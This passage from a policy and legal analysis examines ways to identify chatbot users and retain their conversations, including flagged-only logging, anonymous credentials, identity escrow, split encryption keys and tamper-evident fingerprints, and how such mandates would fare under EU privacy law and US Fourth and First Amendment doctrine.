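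In *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (Piratenpartei, 2026), the Pirate Party, which opposes the bill, cites federal police figures on how long providers need to keep the addresses. The police analyzed about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. Storing addresses for 14 days would have let them match about 85 percent of the cases to an internet connection, and 26 days about 90 percent. Extending storage from 26 days to the bill's three months could therefore add at most about 10 percentage points, or 6,600 cases. Each of these could involve a child in danger, but the extension would more than triple the storage period. The police and the government caution that the figures may not apply to other crimes.

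Experts disagreed sharply about the planned storage of IP addresses at a hearing on October 7, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said the three-month storage period was arbitrary. The Piratenpartei says the government plans neither an expiry date for the law nor a separate evaluation of the storage, so it may never become clear whether a shorter period would have been enough. The bill was still before parliament in mid-November.

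The German preservation order would apparently not cover a chatbot company's logs, because it applies to telecom traffic data and the bill has separate rules for digital services. Under a similar order for AI companies, investigators would have weeks to freeze a chat, rather than the days they have with telecom data, because the usual deletion period is 30 days.

### Keeping only flagged records

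A provider could also use software to scan each request as the model handles it and store only the few that are flagged. Goemans and colleagues propose this for companies that run models on behalf of cloud customers. The provider would keep and inspect a log only when a "high-precision qualifier" pointed to a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Where possible, they would add a second signal. A flagged request together with a jump in computing use could justify opening selected logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for both.

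The base-rate problem is less serious for storage than for police referrals. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of a billion users would let the provider delete the records of about 999 million people. The other million could fairly object, because being in an archive of suspicious conversations looks worse than being in an archive of everyone's. Their records would need short deletion deadlines after human review.

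A provider that keeps only flagged logs loses evidence of misuse that people recognize later. If scientists discover in June that a common laboratory technique can make a toxin more dangerous, the provider can update its detector, but it will already have deleted March's unflagged questions about the technique. This method is also poor at finding campaigns spread over many accounts, such as the distillation networks, because a detector that judged each prompt separately might not have flagged any of their prompts. Keeping all logs for 30 days and scanning them again just before deletion would recover some of these cases.

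Anthropic's practice of keeping flagged text much longer than other API content is the closest existing example of a flagged-only rule. A strict version would also remove the 30-day copy of everything else. It would be hard to apply to customers who run their own models on rented chips, because the compute provider cannot read their prompts without new technology for scanning protected data.

### Proving age or vetted status without a name

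An anonymous credential lets people prove one fact about themselves and keep the rest private. The EU is building a version of this into its digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) describes the basic process as depending on hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes completely if the data changes.

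1. A government agency checks a person's documents once and lists their attributes, such as name, date of birth and "over 18".
2. It combines each attribute with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The phone stores the signed list, the attributes and the random numbers.
3. A chatbot service asks whether the user is over 18. If the user agrees, the phone sends that attribute, its random number and the signed list.
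4. The service hashes the attribute and random number, finds the result in the list, and checks the agency's signature. The remaining hashes tell it nothing about the user's name or birthday.

The agency has to decide in advance which ages to include. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) notes that 16, 18 and 21 are obvious choices, but that a service may need a different cutoff. Sending the exact date of birth would solve that problem but make the user much easier to recognize.

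Because the signed list is the same every time, two services that compared their records could tell that they had the same customer. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes two ways the EU's age-verification design deals with this. The phone can receive a batch of credentials and use each one only once. In the preferred method, the phone instead produces a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the service that the phone holds a valid signature without revealing the signature.

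Checking whether a credential is still valid can undo this protection. If the service has to look up entry 40,212 on a public list of revoked credentials, that number identifies the user as reliably as a name would. *ShadowPath* (2026) proposes that the user's phone look up the entry itself and prove the credential's status without disclosing the number.

An accrediting body could issue a similar credential marked "approved for security research". An AI company would then know that a user had been vetted, but not who the user was. However, *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) explains that the EU wallet's specifications include no explicit mechanism to stop several people from pooling their credentials. A person with a clean identity card but no training might combine it with a biologist's diploma and appear to be one qualified applicant. One proposed fix needs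 calculations that the secure chips now in use do not allow.

Anonymous credentials let a provider control access without learning users' names. If police find a dangerous conversation, the provider cannot identify the user. It may also fail to recognize a banned user who returns with a new proof. A credential can prevent this by generating a fixed pseudonym for each service, so that a chatbot company recognizes a returning user but cannot match the pseudonym with one at another company. A fixed pseudonym might have exposed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account without a passport check.

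Europe will soon test the basic technology on a large scale, though later than planned. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, free for individuals, by December 24, 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official now expects a launch in the first half of 2027 and that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. Using the wallet will be optional.

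### Names held by a third party

Identity escrow makes it possible to recover a user's name. A separate organization, the escrow agent, checks the user's passport and issues a random number, say 7318, for use with one AI company. The company attaches 7318 to the account and its logs. If a court later approves a request, the agent reveals who holds that number. Until then, the verified name stays with the agent and the conversations stay with the company, so a thief would have to break into both to connect them.

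In a more advanced version, the user encrypts their name so that only the agent can read it and gives the encrypted name to the AI company. A zero-knowledge proof shows the company that the encrypted name matches a valid identity document. The agent does not need a list of who uses which service, because it sees a name only when someone presents the encrypted name with a court order.

Escrow would give investigators most of what they get from an identity check, with some delay. The AI company could not use customers' names, so the escrow agent would have to do tasks such as comparing them with a sanctions list. The EU's Court of Justice requires a similar separation within a single internet provider, but with escrow two organizations would have to break the rules instead of one.

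Current arrangements for AI only resemble escrow. Anthropic can view the passport images that Persona holds without asking a court, and the Chinese authorities can match a chatbot user's phone number with the carrier's records. A third party protects users only if something stops providers and governments from asking it for names whenever they like. A government could also pass a law requiring the third party to hand over its whole list.

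### A log key split among five holders

The same idea can protect the conversations themselves. The provider encrypts its logs, and several organizations each hold part of the key. For example, a court, the data protection authority, the AI provider, an audit firm and a civil liberties group could each hold a part, and any three of the five could open the log together.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Take a key of 42 and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The provider chooses two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and calculates:

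f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x² (mod 101)

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 65, holder 2 receives f(2) = 3, and the other three receive 58, 28 and 14. The provider then erases the key and the two random numbers. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate where it crosses zero, which is the key. For the first three holders:

key = 3 × 65 − 3 × 3 + 58 = 244 = 42 (mod 101)

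Two holders can't learn anything about the key without the third. Holders 1 and 2, for example, would know only that the key equals 85 plus the third holder's share, which could be any number from 0 to 100. Each number would give a different key, so all 101 keys remain equally likely. A real key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for anyone to try.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| A thief steals one share | The log stays closed |
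| A thief steals two shares | The log stays closed, but one more share would open it |
| Two holders lose their shares or refuse to help | The other three can still open the log |
| Three holders lose their shares | Nobody can ever open it |
| Three holders collude | They can open it without a court order |

If each holder independently had a 5 percent chance of losing control of its share in a given year, the chance of at least three losing control would be about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key holder.

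That calculation fails if the same cause affects several holders. A government could order three of them to cooperate and forbid them to talk about it, or put loyal officials in charge of the court and the data protection authority. Placing holders in different countries makes this harder, but it also slows legitimate requests. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls, with each key split between two federal agencies. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so the split did little to reassure people who distrusted the government, and the plan failed.

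Requiring every holder to take part would prevent three of them from colluding, but it would make accidents more damaging. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat its election because one of three trustees had lost a key share and the system needed all three. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, avoids this problem with a backup that any five of seven people can restore.

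Another flaw in the simple version is that once three holders have reassembled the key, they can read everybody's conversations, even if the court approved access to only one. A better system encrypts each conversation under its own key and lets the holders unlock that key together without assembling a master key. They could then open one user's log from March 12 without unlocking the rest.

Split keys would allow lookups but make searches of old conversations impractical, because the key holders would have to decrypt each one. They protect only what is in the archive, so a dishonest provider could still save an unencrypted copy before encrypting the official one.

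### Fingerprints that reveal changes

A court that opens a log also needs to know whether it is genuine. At present it has to trust the provider's copy. Hashes could also help with this. Each evening, the provider would hash each conversation together with a random number, combine the hashes in pairs, hash the results, and repeat until one fingerprint remains, which it would publish.

To show later that a conversation is unchanged, the provider reveals it along with the hashes needed to recalculate the fingerprint. For a day with 3 billion conversations, that takes 32 hashes. Nobody has to see any other conversation. Without the random numbers, someone could hash a guess, such as a short question about a named person, and see whether it matched. The provider can also delete a conversation and its random number on schedule without changing the published fingerprint.

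Web browsers already rely on this technique to detect fraudulent website certificates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a much more ambitious version to help countries verify agreements on AI. Devices on every cable into and out of a data center would hash all the traffic, and an inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector could later pick some at random and have a secure facility check the original data. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however many records there were. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

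Random checks can detect widespread cheating but are likely to miss one altered conversation. Among 3 billion records, 3,200 checks have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a particular one. A defendant who knew which conversation mattered could instead demand proof for that one. A lawyer in Brazil says OpenAI passed off a user's questions alone as the complete record. A provider could not do that if the fingerprint covered both sides of the exchange.

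A fingerprint cannot show that a record was accurate when the provider made it. If the provider omits a conversation, or alters it before the evening's calculation, the fingerprint will still be valid even though the log is false. The cable devices address this by hashing traffic as it passes, but they create a privacy problem because the data center must keep the original data for as long as an inspector might ask to check it. A system that exposes only hashes could therefore still require the provider to store everything.

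## How AI mandates fare under constitutional and human rights tests

None of the rulings described so far concerned a law that makes AI companies identify all their users or store all their conversations. Lawyers have to predict how courts would treat such a law from cases about phones, banks and hotels. The prediction depends heavily on the design, so this section compares four mandates:

1. A compute check, which makes providers identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.
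2. A universal ID check, which makes every chatbot user prove who they are.
3. A one-year log, which makes providers keep all conversations for a year, including those that users delete.
4. Capability vetting, which requires identity checks and logs only for the most dangerous capabilities, such as writing working exploits or modifying pathogens.

### Whether EU telecom privacy law covers chatbots

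Most of the European retention rulings interpret the 2002 privacy directive, which applies to electronic communications services. IAPP's *New European Electronic Communications Code means the application of the ePrivacy Directive* explains that a later telecoms code extended the directive to internet messaging. Zwenneblog (2024), a Leiden University law blog, quotes the code's definition, which covers the direct exchange of information between "a finite number of persons" who choose the recipients.

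Two colleagues who discuss a contract on WhatsApp are using a service that fits this definition. If one of them pastes the same contract into a chatbot, only one person takes part, so the chatbot probably falls outside it. A group chat inside a chatbot app might qualify, unless it is only a minor feature of another service. EDRi's *Europe’s cookie law is really a law about surveillance* objects that the same message can receive different protection depending on how the law classifies the company.

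SAICC's *Companionship without privacy* argues that the ePrivacy Directive already applies to AI companions. That is partly right, because the directive's rule on cookies covers any service that stores or reads data on a user's device. But its rules on confidential communications, which matter most for retention, apply more narrowly. The EU had planned to replace the directive with a new regulation. Breyer's *ePrivacy Regulation* reports that the Commission announced in its 2025 work program that it intended to withdraw that proposal, which would leave the directive in force.

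The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to chatbots and requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A national retention law can override both this duty and a user's request for deletion, but the law must be proportionate. It must also meet stricter conditions for data about health, religion, politics or sex life, which a provider cannot avoid storing if it keeps every conversation.

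The Court of Justice has already used the GDPR to prohibit general data retention by hosting companies, so a government would gain little by arguing that a chatbot is not a telecom service. The classification matters more when a company chooses to reuse messages, because the ePrivacy Directive generally requires a messaging company to get users' consent first, while the GDPR sometimes lets a company rely on its legitimate interests instead.

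### Content or business record

A mandate to retain chatbot logs should be harder to justify than the metadata retention in the Luxembourg cases, because the logs contain what people wrote. The Russian law in *Podchasov* impaired the essence of the right to private life partly because it required the storage of everyone's content. A law that impairs the essence of a right fails however serious the crimes it targets.

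A government could reply that a mandate leaves the essence of the right to privacy intact if the police can open only one user's log at a time, with a judge's approval. The Court of Justice's 2015 *Schrems* ruling offers some support, since the court objected there to laws that give authorities access to content "on a generalised basis". But the mandate would still have to be strictly necessary, and under *SpaceNet*, strict access rules cannot make up for excessive storage.

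The opposing view is that a conversation with a chatbot is a business record, like a letter to a bank. The secrecy of correspondence prevents the postal service from reading the letter, but it doesn't prevent the bank that receives it from keeping it. Christakis, who wants better protection for users, accepts that a chatbot conversation is currently "an ordinary record" in law, without the protection the same words would have in a doctor's or lawyer's office.

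Some American rulings also support this view. In the New York Times case, Judge Stein reasoned that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. In the Heppner case, Judge Jed Rakoff considered whether about 31 documents recording the defendant's exchanges with Claude were privileged. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that neither the court nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) reports that Rakoff relied heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to keep conversations, train models on them and disclose them to the authorities. Heppner therefore could not reasonably expect his exchanges to stay confidential.

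*Heppner* is weaker support than it looks because it concerned legal privilege, which is easier to lose than the right to be free from unreasonable searches, and because the FBI had a warrant. Lawfare published a criticism that Rakoff gave the privacy policy too much weight, since lawyers can store privileged documents with a cloud company without losing the privilege. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling left open what happens if the chatbot is not publicly available, its provider has a different privacy policy, or a lawyer tells the client to use it. A week before *Heppner*, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of someone representing themselves.

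The business-record view is largely right about what a provider may keep for its own purposes. It is a much weaker defense of a mandate, because a mandate matters only when the provider would otherwise have deleted the record. A conversation that a company stores only because the state requires it to is not a business record in the usual sense. The view is weakest for AI agents, whose logs can contain emails from people who never dealt with the provider.

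Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies it to AI companies' referrals to the police. On this theory, a patient who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis has shared the diagnosis for that purpose, and it makes little difference whether the stored answer counts as content or as a business record.

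### The four mandates under the European test

All four mandates have aims that European courts accept, and suitability is easy to show. The table gives the likely result at each of the remaining steps.

| Mandate | Suitability | Strict necessity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute check | Passes | Probably passes | Favors the mandate |
| Universal ID check | Passes | Doubtful | Close, depending on the safeguards |
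| One-year log | Passes | Fails | Against the mandate |
| Capability vetting | Passes until open-weight models catch up | Probably passes | Favors the mandate if users can appeal |

The compute check is strongest on necessity, because it affects so few people. If 100 customers crossed the threshold and each named 20 directors and owners, the records would cover 2,000 people. A government also can't learn who controls these companies without asking for names. The check is weakest on suitability, since it misses people who misuse finished models. A court might also find some of the details excessive, because home addresses and nationalities for every director would be harder to justify than names and ownership shares.

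The precedents that best support the universal ID check are the Strasbourg court's SIM card ruling in *Breyer* and the Court of Justice's exception for civil identity data. But both courts considered names fairly harmless because the records did not show what the customers had done. A chatbot company would hold customers' names along with their conversations. It might also hold facial templates, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data when a company uses them to identify people.

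The necessity test is the hardest for this mandate to pass. A service can check age to protect children without learning names, and vetting only a small group of users to prevent dangerous uses would intrude on far fewer people. The government's best reply is that neither option would identify an ordinary user who turned out to be a fraudster or a stalker. A court that accepted this might still require a separate organization to hold the names until a judge approved a request for them.

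The one-year log mandate is strongest on suitability, because the logs would sometimes preserve the only evidence of a serious crime. It fails on necessity, because in *SpaceNet* the Court of Justice rejected a law that required metadata to be kept for ten weeks, and this mandate would require content to be kept for about five times as long. A court might also reject the mandate before reaching necessity, for impairing the essence of the right.

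Advocate General Szpunar proposed allowing general retention if companies keep different kinds of data strictly apart. Even if the Court adopted his proposal, it would probably not make retaining the log lawful. A telecom company can store names in one database and locations in another, but a chatbot user may put a name, an address and a diagnosis into one sentence, and no company could reliably separate them without destroying the record's value as evidence.

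Capability vetting is strongest on the necessity test because it limits both the identity check and the log to people who request a particular dangerous capability. The closest telecom precedent is targeted retention, but that covers people or places linked to serious crime, whereas most vetted users would be honest researchers. Still, those researchers would know about the log and could use the ordinary model instead.

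An AI mandate is most vulnerable to legal challenge in its definition of what it covers. A law that covered "dangerous capabilities" without specifying them would leave users unable to tell when a provider had to log their activity. A state that required companies to vet users would also need to provide an appeal, since a wrongful refusal could stop someone's research.

### Why American courts may allow the record but not the search

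In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures but restricts only the government. A company that stores its own customers' records is therefore not conducting a search, even if a law requires the storage. The search happens later, when officials obtain the records. European courts, by contrast, treat the storage itself as an interference that the state must justify.

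The main precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act let the Treasury make banks record their customers' identities and copy their checks. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that a bank obeying this order acted as a government agent and seized its customers' records. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three, because the government could obtain the records only through existing legal process.

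The justices also noted that banks were parties to the transactions and that most had kept similar records voluntarily. Congress had acted partly because some larger banks had stopped photocopying checks. An AI mandate aimed at providers that delete their logs would have a similar purpose. But the Treasury limited the copying duty to checks over $100, so it was narrower than a duty to keep everything. A check also reveals much less than a year of conversations. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined the majority, warned that financial records could reveal people's beliefs and associations, and that a much broader reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

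Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records because they had given the bank the information. The bank's legal duty to keep the records did not change this, according to a Tax Notes summary. Together, the two rulings let the government require banks to keep records and then obtain them without a warrant. The principle that people lose their privacy claim when they give information to a company became known as the third-party doctrine.

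*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows that a court can strike down a rule giving police access to records while leaving the duty to keep those records in place. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest information for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because it gave hotels no opportunity for review before they had to comply, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. The record-keeping duty survived. So did a rule requiring photo ID from some guests, such as those who paid cash or stayed less than 12 hours, as Associated Press' *High court voids routine police check hotel registries* reports.

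Court review before a company complies could be fairly light. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that the process might resemble a subpoena, which a company can challenge before complying. Officers who feared that a hotel would alter its register could guard it until the hearing, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules police need warrant to see hotel guest lists* (2015).

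The compute check could probably meet this standard if the Commerce Department had to issue a subpoena before seeing a provider's customer files. A rule that let officials browse those files at will would be much more vulnerable. But *Patel* protected the hotels, not their guests. A provider that did not object could hand over the records without a hearing, and its customers would need a separate right to stop it.

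### From phone locations to chatbot conversations

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gave customers such a right for some phone records. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Supreme Court held, five to four, that obtaining them was a search, and refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed so much and because people can hardly avoid creating them.

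In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to search for phones that were within 150 meters at about the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data on 19 unnamed users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

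The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The justices ruled, six to three, that a search had taken place. The majority held that the police have no exemption for a few hours of data, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone apps. It compared the data to emails, documents and photos that users regard as their own even though Google stores them.

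The majority left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the warrant's last two steps invalid because the police, not a judge, chose whose data to examine further. Prosecutors may still be able to use the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

*Chatrie* considerably strengthens the claim that police need a warrant for chatbot conversations. EFF, a digital rights group, had already compared a chat thread to a handwritten diary, and a panel summarized by Perkins Coie had argued that chatbots are now as much a part of daily life as the phones in *Carpenter*. The government could answer that using a chatbot is optional, but the justices rejected a similar argument about a location service that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on, by the government's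 estimate.

The government's better argument is that chatbot users, unlike Google's users, want the provider's system to use what they submit. The majority said that Google's users had not "truly shared" their locations because they did not want anyone else to see or use them. But a chatbot user can want software to process a question without wanting the company's staff or the police to read it.

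Lower courts may still disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), written almost two months before *Chatrie*, found no federal ruling on whether chatbot users have a reasonable expectation of privacy. William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had held that people generally have no such expectation in their Google searches, which resemble chatbot questions more closely than location data does.

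Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but relied on property rights. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history, so Gorsuch considered it Chatrie's property. Many chatbot users have similar control over their chats. A requirement to keep logs for one year would take away users' power to delete their chats and so weaken the property argument for protecting those chats.

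Gorsuch also wrote that the government conducts a search when it makes a company look through someone's data on its behalf. If other justices agreed, requiring providers to scan every conversation for dangerous requests could raise a Fourth Amendment problem that requiring them only to store the conversations would not. Scanning, the design that keeps the fewest records, might then be harder to defend in the United States than in Europe.

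Federal law already protects chats to some extent. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers are the "contents" of communications under the Stored Communications Act, so the police need a warrant to obtain them from a provider. Pfefferkorn cites Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue that the statute does not require a human recipient. If they are right, the lack of a human recipient, which probably excludes chatbots from the EU's telecom directive, does not exclude them from the American statute. A subpoena can be enough for other records, such as account details, so a name collected through a universal ID check would have less protection than the conversation attached to it.

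A warrant offers less protection when it doesn't name a suspect. In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case obtained a warrant for the account of a ChatGPT user they knew only by an online username. The user had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a Star Trek character, and investigators used that question to specify the account in the warrant. They were seeking one person, but the same method could produce a list of everyone who had asked a given question. Pfefferkorn warns that such requests could spread as geofence warrants did. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

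Google ended this practice for its location service in 2025 by moving the data to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A retention mandate could prohibit an AI company from making a similar change. *Chatrie* concerned access, not storage, so *Shultz* would still support such a mandate even if police needed a warrant for every conversation in the archive.

### Anonymous speech

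The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to the universal ID check than the Fourth. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist literature from abroad. A chatbot user is often both a writer and a reader. Someone might ask about a political movement and then ask for help with a leaflet, and the ID check would attach a name to both requests.

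A government could reply that the provider would keep the name private, whereas Ohio had required Margaret McIntyre to print hers on her leaflets. It could also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. But that ruling depended on the state's power to keep sexual material from children. Most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for children to read, and an age check need not reveal a name. An identity check on every user is therefore much harder to defend than one limited to sexual content. Capability vetting is also easier to defend, because people who want to stay anonymous can still use the ordinary model.

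Opponents of the one-year log could argue that it deters people from discussing politics or religion. EPIC's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* made a similar point about hotel registers, which can reveal who attended a political or religious meeting. But in *Shultz*, the justices called the ACLU's claim that bank records could expose its members premature, because the government had not yet asked for that information. A group challenging the log might have to wait until investigators requested its members' conversations, or show that fear of such requests had already stopped people from using chatbots.
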